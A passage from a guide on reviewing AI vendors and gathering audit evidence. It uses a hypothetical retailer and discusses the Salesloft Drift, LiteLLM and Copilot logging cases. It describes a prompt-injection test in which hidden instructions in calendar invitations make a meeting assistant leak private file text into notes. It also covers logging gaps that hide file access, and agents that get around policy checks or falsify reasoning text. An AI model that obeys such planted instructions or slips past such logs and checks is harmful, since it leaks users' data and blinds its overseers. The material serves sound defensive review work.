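A vendor can add an AI assistant in a routine update. The change is sometimes mentioned in release notes or in notices about subprocessors, the other companies that receive customers' data from the vendor. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, lists three new subprocessors on its *Trust Center* for 2026, starting in February, March and May, including a chatbot called Ada. The retailer should also check which outside apps its employees have connected to company email and files, since many AI tools arrive that way without a purchase.

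The same product can pose a small risk to one customer and a large one to another. The security companies Cloudflare and Sophos both used Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for websites. Cloudflare had connected it to Salesforce, where it kept customer support records, but Sophos had not (Sophos, 2025). When thieves stole Drift's access keys in August 2025, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Sophos judged the risk to its own customers' data to be much lower. Sophos also reported that Secureworks had shut down its Drift account in April.

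The retailer should therefore rank each connection by what the AI can read, what it can change or send, and whether outsiders can supply text that it reads. An assistant that reads private files and also receives messages from outsiders should rank highest, as EchoLeak showed.

Ranking also keeps the work manageable. Suppose 45 of the retailer's suppliers have AI features, a full review takes two days and a short one takes two hours. Full reviews for all 45 would take 90 days. If only eight need a full review and the rest get a short one, the total falls to about 25 days.

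### What a standard questionnaire covers

Salesloft's page gives a fair picture of what customers normally ask. Salesloft confirms that it has a yearly outside audit and penetration test, a disaster recovery plan, cyber insurance and single sign-on for employees, and that it deletes customer data on request. These questions matter just as much for an AI vendor, since an attacker may simply break into its servers. Salesloft also confirms that it has an AI policy, but a buyer would have to read the policy to learn whether it covers the product or only which chatbots Salesloft's staff may use.

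The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a questionnaire for cloud vendors, the CAIQ, and a newer one for AI, the AI-CAIQ. Each is based on one of the Alliance's lists of control objectives. The cloud list has 197 objectives in 17 domains. The AI list keeps those domains and adds one called Model Security, and it had 243 objectives when the Alliance released it in 2025. If the AI list kept every objective from the cloud list, those would make up about four-fifths of it. A vendor that has completed the CAIQ can therefore reuse many answers, and a buyer with little time can concentrate on the remaining questions.

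AI questionnaires can also leave out security. *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* (Bali, 2026), written on behalf of Darktrace, which sells AI security products, gives one sample question for each of five categories. The samples cover governance frameworks and certificates, bias, types of model, testing of outputs, and trust between analysts and the AI. They help a buyer judge whether a product is good, but none covers what the AI can access or how a customer can stop it. The question about certificates also favours Darktrace, which holds a certificate for AI management.

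### Questions to add

| Question | Why it matters | An answer that needs following up |
|---|---|---|
| Do you or your suppliers train models on our data? | Nobody can easily find or delete text that a model has learned | "We never sell your data" |
| Which model handles our data, and whose is it? | The data goes to that company too | "Our proprietary AI" |
| How will you warn us before the model changes? | Old test results may no longer hold | "You always get the latest model" |
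| How did you test for prompt injection? | One failed attack is weak evidence of safety | "We have guardrails" |
| What permissions does the AI have, and can we reduce them? | They limit what an attacker can gain | "The same as the user's" |
| Which logs can we see, and for how long? | Prompts and tool calls may exist only at the vendor | "Available on request" |
| How do we switch the AI off and keep the product? | The on-call manager needs a switch that works at night | "Contact support" |
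| How soon will you report a suspected incident? | Customers can't replace stolen keys until they know | "Without undue delay" |

The questions about training, model changes and prompt injection have no close equivalent in an ordinary vendor review. The other five extend questions a good reviewer already asks about any connected product.

Reviewers need to persist with the second question, because the product a customer sees may pass data through several companies. Merritt Baer, chief security officer of the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, argues in VentureBeat's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats* (2026) that companies think they have approved an AI vendor but have approved "an interface, not the underlying system".

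The retailer can check several of the vendor's answers in an afternoon with a trial account. It can look at the permissions the product requests when connected, then plant a file containing a made-up phrase and ask the assistant about the phrase from an account that shouldn't have access to the file. It can also switch the AI off, time how long it keeps working, and see whether the logs recorded all of this.

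For injection tests, the vendor should report the number of attempts, the model version, the date and whether the attacker adapted after each failure. The retailer needs the vendor's permission before running its own attacks. It can't check from outside whether a vendor trains on its data, so it has to rely on the contract.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift connected to its customers' other systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a password. Salesloft, whose investigators came from Google's security firm Mandiant, says an intruder got into its account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

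Salesforce was the best-known target of the Salesloft Drift thefts, but not the only one. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) first repeated Salesloft's assurance that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, they reported that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

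The account in Cloudflare (2025) shows how the theft looked to a customer.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce system with a stolen credential |
| 17 August | The intruder copies the text of its support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's Salesforce connections and posts a notice on its website |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
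| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

A conventional review could have prevented the loss at Cloudflare. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the same thieves tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta sells identity products, but it has little to gain from praising this setting, since customers can turn it on without buying anything from Okta. CyberScoop explains that many companies skip the restriction because it takes manual work and help from every vendor. A reviewer can make the restriction easier to set up by asking for the vendor's list of addresses before signing.

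A thorough reviewer would also have checked what was in the support cases, because a form that describes the data as "support correspondence" doesn't show that it may include passwords or keys. Cloudflare never asked customers to send these, but some did, and Cloudflare later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text.

A vendor review that covered AI specifically would have added little. It would have helped mainly by leading companies to review Drift if they had filed it as a marketing widget and never reviewed it. Asking whether a website chat agent needs to read every support case is useful, but it is an ordinary least-privilege question.

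Neither review would have revealed the intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account, because Salesloft itself apparently didn't know about the intruder. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that the company still hadn't explained how the intruder got in.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through a single interface. Programmers install it from PyPI, the public index of Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions on PyPI that searched the machines they were installed on for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent these to an outside server.

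*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM used on its own software and that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and ran it in an environment that also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, are unusually frank about its mistakes.

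Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. By default, the scripts LiteLLM shared for finding affected installations check only jobs that started before 12:44. If NHS Digital is right, a team that kept the default would miss jobs from the last 54 minutes. LiteLLM itself advises checking everything installed up to 16:00.

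Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed at the start of April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor has not confirmed this or explained how anyone got from LiteLLM to its data, so outsiders can't tell which of its controls failed.

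LiteLLM's account of the breach describes ordinary credential-stealing code that ran without misleading any model. VentureBeat, however, presents the breach as an example of an attacker poisoning a tool's description to mislead an agent.

Vendor review often misses a package like this because nobody buys it. Conventional dependency management would have helped. Projects that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe, and so were users of its official Docker image, which pins the versions of everything it includes. A conventional review of LiteLLM's release process could also have found the shared environment and the long-lived credentials. But TechInformed reports that LiteLLM advertised two security certifications, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and a reviewer who accepted those might have looked no further.

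An AI-aware review would have helped Mercor's customers more than it would have helped Mercor. A standard list of subprocessors covers companies that handle data and usually omits free software. A customer who asked Mercor what software connected its product to the models might have learned about LiteLLM, and could then have asked how Mercor updated it and which keys it could access.

Reviewers could not have predicted the malicious release from any questionnaire. According to TechInformed, a bug in the malware caused the crash that exposed it, so a better-written version might have remained available longer.

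### Whether these were AI failures

Both cases arguably support the view that AI needs no special vendor review. Attackers stole access tokens in the Salesloft case and put malware in a software package in the LiteLLM case. Neither attack involved a model following an attacker's instructions. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a similar token theft in late October 2025, in which attackers used tokens stolen from Gainsight, another popular business application, to enter customers' Salesforce systems. The repairs were also conventional. Salesloft replaced credentials and cut permissions, and LiteLLM began separating its build steps and moving to short-lived credentials.

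The objection is right about the causes, and it also supports ranking vendors by their access to other systems. Chat agents and model gateways are attractive targets because they hold keys to many other systems. Gainsight held similar keys, so it deserved a similar rank. A company that reviews anything labelled AI most closely will waste effort on harmless writing aids and may overlook a vendor like Gainsight.

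These cases don't test the AI-specific questions, however. A vendor could have given perfect answers about training, model changes and prompt injection and still lost its customers' tokens. The reason to ask about injection is that EchoLeak and the attack tests on current models show that an assistant can leak data even when every key remains safe.

### Contract terms and later reviews

The Drift case shows why an incident clause should require vendors to tell customers promptly when access tokens are stolen. In its 20 August notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Cloudflare received a direct warning three days later. An earlier warning would not have saved its data, which was taken by 17 August, but Cloudflare could have started replacing the exposed tokens sooner.

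The retailer could ask for these terms:

- The vendor reports a suspected incident within 24 hours, without waiting to confirm it.
- The report goes to a named security contact as well as onto a web page.
- It states whether keys or tokens may be in someone else's hands, even if the vendor isn't sure.
- The vendor sends corrections as it learns more, and keeps its logs until the customer has finished investigating.

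A contract clause on model changes should define a change to include a new model provider, a new model version, new permissions, and any new use of customer data for training. Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a new provider and 14 for a new version, except for urgent security fixes, which the vendor can report the same day. A vendor that rents its model may get little warning itself, but it can at least promise to pass on whatever notice it receives. The customer also needs the right to switch off the AI, or end the contract without penalty, if the new version fails the customer's tests.

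A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a furniture shop. The shop can still limit what the product can access, leave the AI feature off, or buy from another vendor.

When a vendor gives notice of a change, staff should repeat the saved tests and compare the results with the earlier ones. They should also schedule a review in case no notice comes, perhaps once a year for vendors in the highest rank. A newer model may resist attacks better, but the same update may give it access to more files.

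### How many organisations check AI before using it

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of respondents' organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The Forum wrote the report with Accenture, which sells security consulting. According to AB magazine, a publication for accountants, the sample was 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector security leaders in 92 countries.

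The 27-point increase is far too large to be chance in a random sample of that size, but a change in who answered could explain part of it. People who advise the Forum on cybersecurity also probably work at better-prepared organisations than most. By comparison, only 48% of large UK businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

According to the World Economic Forum, 64% of organisations have a process for assessing their tools, made up of 40% that review them periodically and 24% that assess them only once. The second group, more than a third of those with a process, could miss a later change of model.

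The survey question was about tools, so a company could truthfully answer yes because it tests its own chatbot, even if it has never asked its payroll supplier about AI. A company with a process may also not put every tool through it, as WitnessAI's finding on unapproved agents suggests.

### Reviewing a meeting assistant

Suppose the retailer's buying team wants an assistant that joins video calls, writes notes and answers questions using calendars and shared files. The assistant gets the top rank because it can read private files and any supplier can send it text in a calendar invitation. The vendor and its answers are invented.

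| Question | Answer received | What the retailer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Neither the vendor nor its model provider trains on customer data | It can't check this, so the promise goes in the contract |
| Model | The vendor names the provider and version | Call notes go to a second company, so staff will keep the assistant out of calls about pay |
| Model changes | The vendor posts a notice on the day | This leaves no time to repeat the tests |
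| Injection tests | An outside firm made 40 attempts last year, and none worked | The test used an older model, and 40 failures could still mean a success rate of about 7% |
| Permissions | It reads calendars and every file the user can open; an administrator can turn off file access | Writing notes doesn't require the files |
| Logs | Customers see questions and answers for 30 days, but not which files the assistant read | Nobody could trace a leak to its source |
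| Off switch | An administrator can stop it | In a trial it stopped within four minutes, but old transcripts stay with the vendor |
| Incidents | The vendor reports within 72 hours of confirming one | The clock starts too late |

With the vendor's permission, the retailer's staff run their own test by sending 50 calendar invitations that contain hidden instructions. In three cases, the assistant copies a line from a private file into the meeting notes, which go to everyone on the call, including the supplier. At that 6% rate, an attacker who sent 20 invitations would have about a 71% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. When an administrator turns off file access and staff repeat the test, the assistant has no files to copy from.

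Connecting fewer accounts also limits what a thief can reach. Larsen and colleagues explain that in the Drift case, the email tokens opened only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift. If the retailer connects 40 buyers and leaves out the other 560 office staff, a thief who steals all the vendor's tokens can read at most 40 people's calendars.

The vendor agrees to give 14 days' notice of model changes and to report suspected incidents within 24 hours, but it won't add a log of the files the assistant reads. The retailer approves the assistant for the 40 buyers, with calendar access only. A break-in at the vendor could still expose transcripts in which buyers discuss prices with suppliers. The head of buying, who wants the product and understands what those transcripts are worth to a competitor, accepts that risk in writing. File access stays off until the vendor can show which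 files the assistant has read and the assistant passes new injection tests.

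## Collecting evidence that an auditor can test

The retailer approved the meeting assistant on condition that its access to files stayed off. A year later, an auditor will want to know whether it did, so the retailer needs a dated record of every change to the setting over the year. The approval form and a screenshot taken on the morning of the audit wouldn't show whether access had been turned on in between.

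Auditors separately test a control's design, meaning whether it would prevent the harm if it worked as described, and its operation, meaning whether it worked throughout the audit period. To test operation, they need a complete list of the occasions when the control should have worked. They draw a sample from that list and check the evidence for each item.

An auditor should sample from a list that includes any cases where the control was skipped. Suppose the retailer requires two people to approve every software release. If the auditor samples last year's releases from the folder of approval forms, every release in the sample will have a form, because releases without one aren't in the folder. The auditor should instead take the list of releases from the system that put them live, and then look for the approvals.

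### What application security already records

An established application security programme already produces much audit evidence. Most of it still counts for an AI system, but each kind has limits.

| Record | What it shows | Where it stops for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scan results | Which flaws the scanner found in each release, and when developers fixed them | The scanner read the refund tool's code but not the model's weights |
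| Change approvals | Who approved each change to the code | The vendor can change the model without a change request at the retailer |
| Access reviews | That a manager checked who and what may issue refunds | The agent's account may issue refunds, but the review can't explain a particular one |
| Patch tickets | How long a known flaw stayed open | Nobody at the retailer opens a ticket when the vendor retrains the model |

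The £100 refund limit is in the tool's code, so change approvals and ordinary tests are enough to show that it was in place all year. Individual decisions are harder to explain. On the old website, an auditor can tell why the site accepted an address change from the request and the version of the code, because the code applies the same rule every time. The agent's code doesn't show why the model generated an £80 refund request, and only a record made at the time can help explain it.

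### One record of one action

Recent proposals for such a record largely agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and the model's reasoning text, and that organisations deploying agents protect those logs from tampering. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the permissions then in force and the versions of the model and the software around it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) emphasises order, because harm usually comes from a sequence of steps: what the agent retrieved, which rule the software checked, whom it consulted and what it then did.

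Suppose the retailer is restarting its agent in stages after an incident, and a person has to approve each refund. A usable record of one refund might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Session and step | Session 58213, step 6 |
| Model and instruction version | Vendor's model, release of 2 October; system instructions, version 41 |
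| Input | The customer's full message about a cracked table leg |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Returns policy, version 12, section 4; no memory notes |
| Tool call | Issue refund, order 4417, £80 |
| Agent identity | The support agent's account, limited to this customer's orders and £100 |
| Human approval | Required; J. Shah approved at 10:41:50 |
| Result | Payment sent, with the bank's reference number |

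If the approval had no timestamp, an auditor could see that J. Shah approved the refund, but not whether that happened before the refund was paid, and so could not tell whether the agent had followed the rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, no number of logged events can settle whether the agent complied.

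The record should also include failed steps. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of only successful actions would show one approved email, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

The reasoning text is a useful lead, but it is the weakest part of the evidence because it can contain falsified steps, as OpenAI's transcripts did.

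Records also need protection from tampering. Nian and colleagues rank this protection from zero to three. At level zero, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. Level one prevents deletion and reordering. At level two, each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Level three adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it. In a test of a tool called Aegis, checking each call and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a small delay compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

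A signed chain reveals changes to existing log entries. It does not reveal events that the software never logged, because they leave no broken link, and buyers may overlook this limit.

### Why running the prompt again proves little

If the record is incomplete, a developer may offer to send the agent the same complaint again and show the auditor what happens. The result may well differ from the original, because a model normally picks each token partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time.

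Identical requests to a language model often produce different outputs, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The main reason, in the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that server load varies. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the arithmetic rounds. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and everything after that token may differ. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the experiment produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs.

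Morph, which sells an AI tool for editing code, also reports that modified software made all the runs match, with roughly 34% overhead. An organisation that runs its own model could accept that overhead. A customer of a hosted model usually doesn't have that choice, and the vendor may have changed something since the event. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that commercial services may change without notice and advises them to archive the raw outputs.

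The information the agent uses also changes. By the time of the audit, the returns policy may be at version 14 and the agent's memory may hold new notes about the customer. Reruns can still give a good estimate of how often the agent does something, but they are poor evidence of what it did at a particular time, such as 10:42 on 3 November.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A full record can be large. If the agent makes 20 tool calls a minute and the model reads 100 kilobytes of text before each one, the retailer will store about 2.9 gigabytes a day, or roughly a terabyte a year. Most of that is repetition, because the same instructions and policy passages appear every time. The retailer can store each version of these texts once and put only its version number and hash in the record. If nine-tenths of the text is repeated, the total falls to about 100 gigabytes a year.

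Privacy is the tighter limit on record-keeping. Complaints contain names and addresses, and sometimes medical details, as when a customer explains that the table collapsed on someone recovering from surgery. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for records that are "minimal enough for privacy", with access and retention set by role. A support manager may need to read the conversation, while someone checking that a refund was within the limit needs only the amount, the account and the time.

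The retailer could keep those short fields for 18 months and delete the full text after six. By the time of an annual audit, the full text of conversations from the first half of the year would be gone. To keep some of it for the audit, an internal auditor can draw a random sample of sessions every quarter and retain their full text. Someone also has to be able to suspend deletion when an incident or a legal dispute begins.

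### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the retailer runs 300 independent injection tests against its agent and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all 300 attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

This is the 95% upper bound, which is roughly three divided by the number of tests when no attack succeeds. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 clean tests. If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6%.

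A bound of 1% isn't very reassuring, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time will probably work at least once in 100 independent tries. The bound also holds only for attacks like those in the test. If the tester used ten tricks 30 times each, and each trick either always works or never does, the 300 tests contain about as much information as ten, and the bound rises to about 26%.

The same formula applies when an auditor samples past records. If the auditor picks 60 refunds at random from the year's complete list and finds a proper approval for each, the share without one is probably below 5%. The formula is more reliable here than in attack testing because the sample is random and the list can no longer change, while an attacker deliberately chooses the next attack and may pick one that nobody tested.

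### After a model update

All of those results apply only to one version of the model. If the vendor replaces it on 1 June, the retailer's tests from March can't support any statement about July. Pooling results across versions doesn't help much. With four versions in a year and 75 clean tests on each, the total is 300, but the bound for any single version is about 4%.

Evidence about controls outside the model stays valid for longer. A test showing that the refund tool rejects a £101 refund still holds after a model update, because the tool's code hasn't changed.

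Each test result should be recorded with the date and the versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. Since a vendor may change the model without saying so, the retailer could also run a small fixed set of prompts every week. A sudden shift in the answers would be a good reason to ask the vendor and repeat the larger test, though it would not prove that the model had changed.

### The files missing from Copilot's log

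Much of the evidence about an AI system bought from a vendor comes from the vendor's own log. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft Copilot's audit log could be wrong in a way that customers were unlikely to notice. The company gives its account in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

Normally, when someone asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the customer's audit log showed that Copilot had read it. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot did so, but the log didn't show that it had opened the file. An employee leaving for a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving the usual log entry. The gap could also appear by accident, and Korman discovered it because Pistachio was building a feature that relied on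 the log.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July. By 10 July the behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracker still showed that the company was trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft later said a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", assigned no CVE number, and told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Michael Bargury of Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier, according to an update to Pistachio's post.

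Microsoft said it did not assign a CVE number because it does so when customers have to act to stay protected, and here the fix reached Copilot automatically. That reasoning makes sense for future use, but the fix couldn't restore the missing entries. A company that had relied on the log in an investigation, or to meet a legal duty, needed to know that its old records might be incomplete. EchoLeak did get a CVE number, although customers had nothing to install. Microsoft had rated that flaw critical, and Pistachio accepts that the different treatment fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

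Some descriptions overstate what happened. The title of heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* suggests false log entries, but the article describes an empty entry. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident but notes that nobody has described a specific harm. Misuse of this logging gap would, however, have been hard to detect afterwards.

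An auditor who samples entries from a vendor's log can check that those entries are accurate, but can't find events that were never logged. To find gaps, the test has to start from known events. The retailer could have staff open 60 files through an assistant, note the times, and then look for all 60 in the log. If the log misses 5% of reads at random, this test has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one gap. Copilot's omissions depended on how the user asked, so the requests should include a summary, a quotation, an answer without links, and a question about two files at once.

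For refunds, the retailer already has an independent list in the bank's record of payments made under the agent's account. Each payment should match one action record, and a payment without a record is itself an audit finding.

A second Microsoft case shows that one successful check isn't enough. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the company found four kinds of administrative change missing from the logs of Microsoft's agent-building tool, although Microsoft's documentation listed them. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations, published the new version and questioned it anonymously, all without leaving a record.

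Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November, two of them were missing again. When Datadog published its findings in March 2026, the logging was still inconsistent, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault. Datadog sells monitoring software and benefits when customers distrust built-in logs, but it published its test procedure and the event names, so a customer can repeat the test. The retailer should repeat it on a schedule and after any large update.

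### What surveys say about audit evidence

Surveys tend to cover programmes and confidence, and rarely audit trails. ISACA found that 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate and explain an AI incident, but their confidence doesn't show that the necessary records exist. Check Point's survey came a little closer to measuring audit practice, finding that only 14% actively enforced and audited an AI security policy.

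In the SANS survey, 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners reported a formal AI risk programme. An auditor wouldn't need to decide which group is right, and could ask for the programme's records instead. The survey mainly covers AI that security teams use in their own work, for instance to read logs or investigate alerts, so it is indirect evidence about the security of a company's AI products.

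Bromiley adds that 44% of leaders said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI policy, and that some of them also claimed to have a formal programme. Muncaster (2026), in *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, repeats the point. The percentages alone don't show this overlap, because they add up to 94%, which is also possible if each leader picked a single answer from a list, as the practitioners apparently did.

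Among practitioners, 54% said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, almost the same share as the year before. Several AI standards exist, so these respondents may not know of them, or may mean that none explains how to test a particular system.

The survey also found that 69% of organisations ran AI-specific assessments of their vendors, while 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% in 2025. Bromiley concludes that the assessments must be form-filling. Some may be, but a company that examines its riskiest vendors closely and trusts the rest could truthfully give both answers.

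### What a certificate can stand in for

A retailer cannot audit all its vendors, so it has to rely on other people's audits for most of them. Vendors of AI products commonly offer one of three documents.

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm examined the vendor's controls. Type 1 covers their design on one date; Type 2 also covers their operation over a period | Whether the AI feature was in scope, and whether anyone tested it for prompt injection |
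| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier found that the vendor's system for managing AI meets the standard | Whether a particular agent resists attacks or logs its actions correctly |
| STAR for AI listing | The vendor has published answers about its AI controls; the higher level also involves outside certification | At the entry level, whether the answers are true, since the vendor assessed itself |

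A Type 2 report is the closest of these to the evidence this section describes, because it lists the auditor's tests and the exceptions they found. The retailer should read the description of the system first, because an assistant that the vendor launched in October may be missing from a report whose period ended in September. Many reports also leave out the vendor's own suppliers, which can include the company that runs the model.

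An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weaker evidence about any one product, because a well-managed company can still ship a product with a faulty log. Copilot passed a second ISO 42001 audit with zero findings, according to a headline in FeedBagel's *Microsoft Copilot Security Vulnerability Allows File Access Without Audit Logging*. That result is consistent with the logging gap, because a management-system audit doesn't check whether each file Copilot reads appears in the log.

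The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI needs the most careful reading because the name covers both a self-assessment and something stronger. Even a self-assessment has some value, because it commits the vendor to specific public statements and the retailer can test a few of them.

Auditors work from samples and within an agreed scope, so the malware in LiteLLM's releases doesn't show that the auditors behind its certifications made a mistake. A buyer who wants to know about a specific control still has to ask for evidence of it.

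### Logging duties in the EU

European law will make some of these records compulsory. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

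These duties do not apply yet, because the amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones them, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of the second group. The firm also notes that proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation, so companies should plan their log retention around the existing privacy rules.

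Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that relies on this exception should ask a lawyer whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. It will also need version records to show what changed and when.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs suits regulators better than auditors. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats it as a baseline for retention schedules, but a company that deletes its logs as soon as it is allowed to will have none from the first half of the year that an annual audit covers.

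The Act also gives little detail about what most logs should contain. It lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs will not capture enough of these events when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight.

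IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, makes a similar point about human oversight in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Teams often offer an organisation chart as proof, but IAPP wants a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the retailer, J. Shah's dated approval is part of that evidence. A refund that Shah refused would be better evidence, because it would show that Shah does not approve every request.

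The retailer's refund agent probably won't fall under these rules, but its suppliers' products may. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep whatever data the office needs to check compliance. This power applies to very large online platforms and to companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system on top of it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

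In the United States, AI companies already have to produce such records under an existing consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

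On 26 October the agency went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies have received such demands too. The agency uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they don't establish that either company broke the law.

The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which is probably why it wants marketing material alongside incident records. If a company has advertised its product as secure, investigators can compare the advertisement with what its staff knew at the time. A furniture retailer is unlikely to receive a 50-page demand of this kind, but if its website tells customers that the support agent is "fully tested", it should be able to produce the test, with its date, number of attempts and model version.
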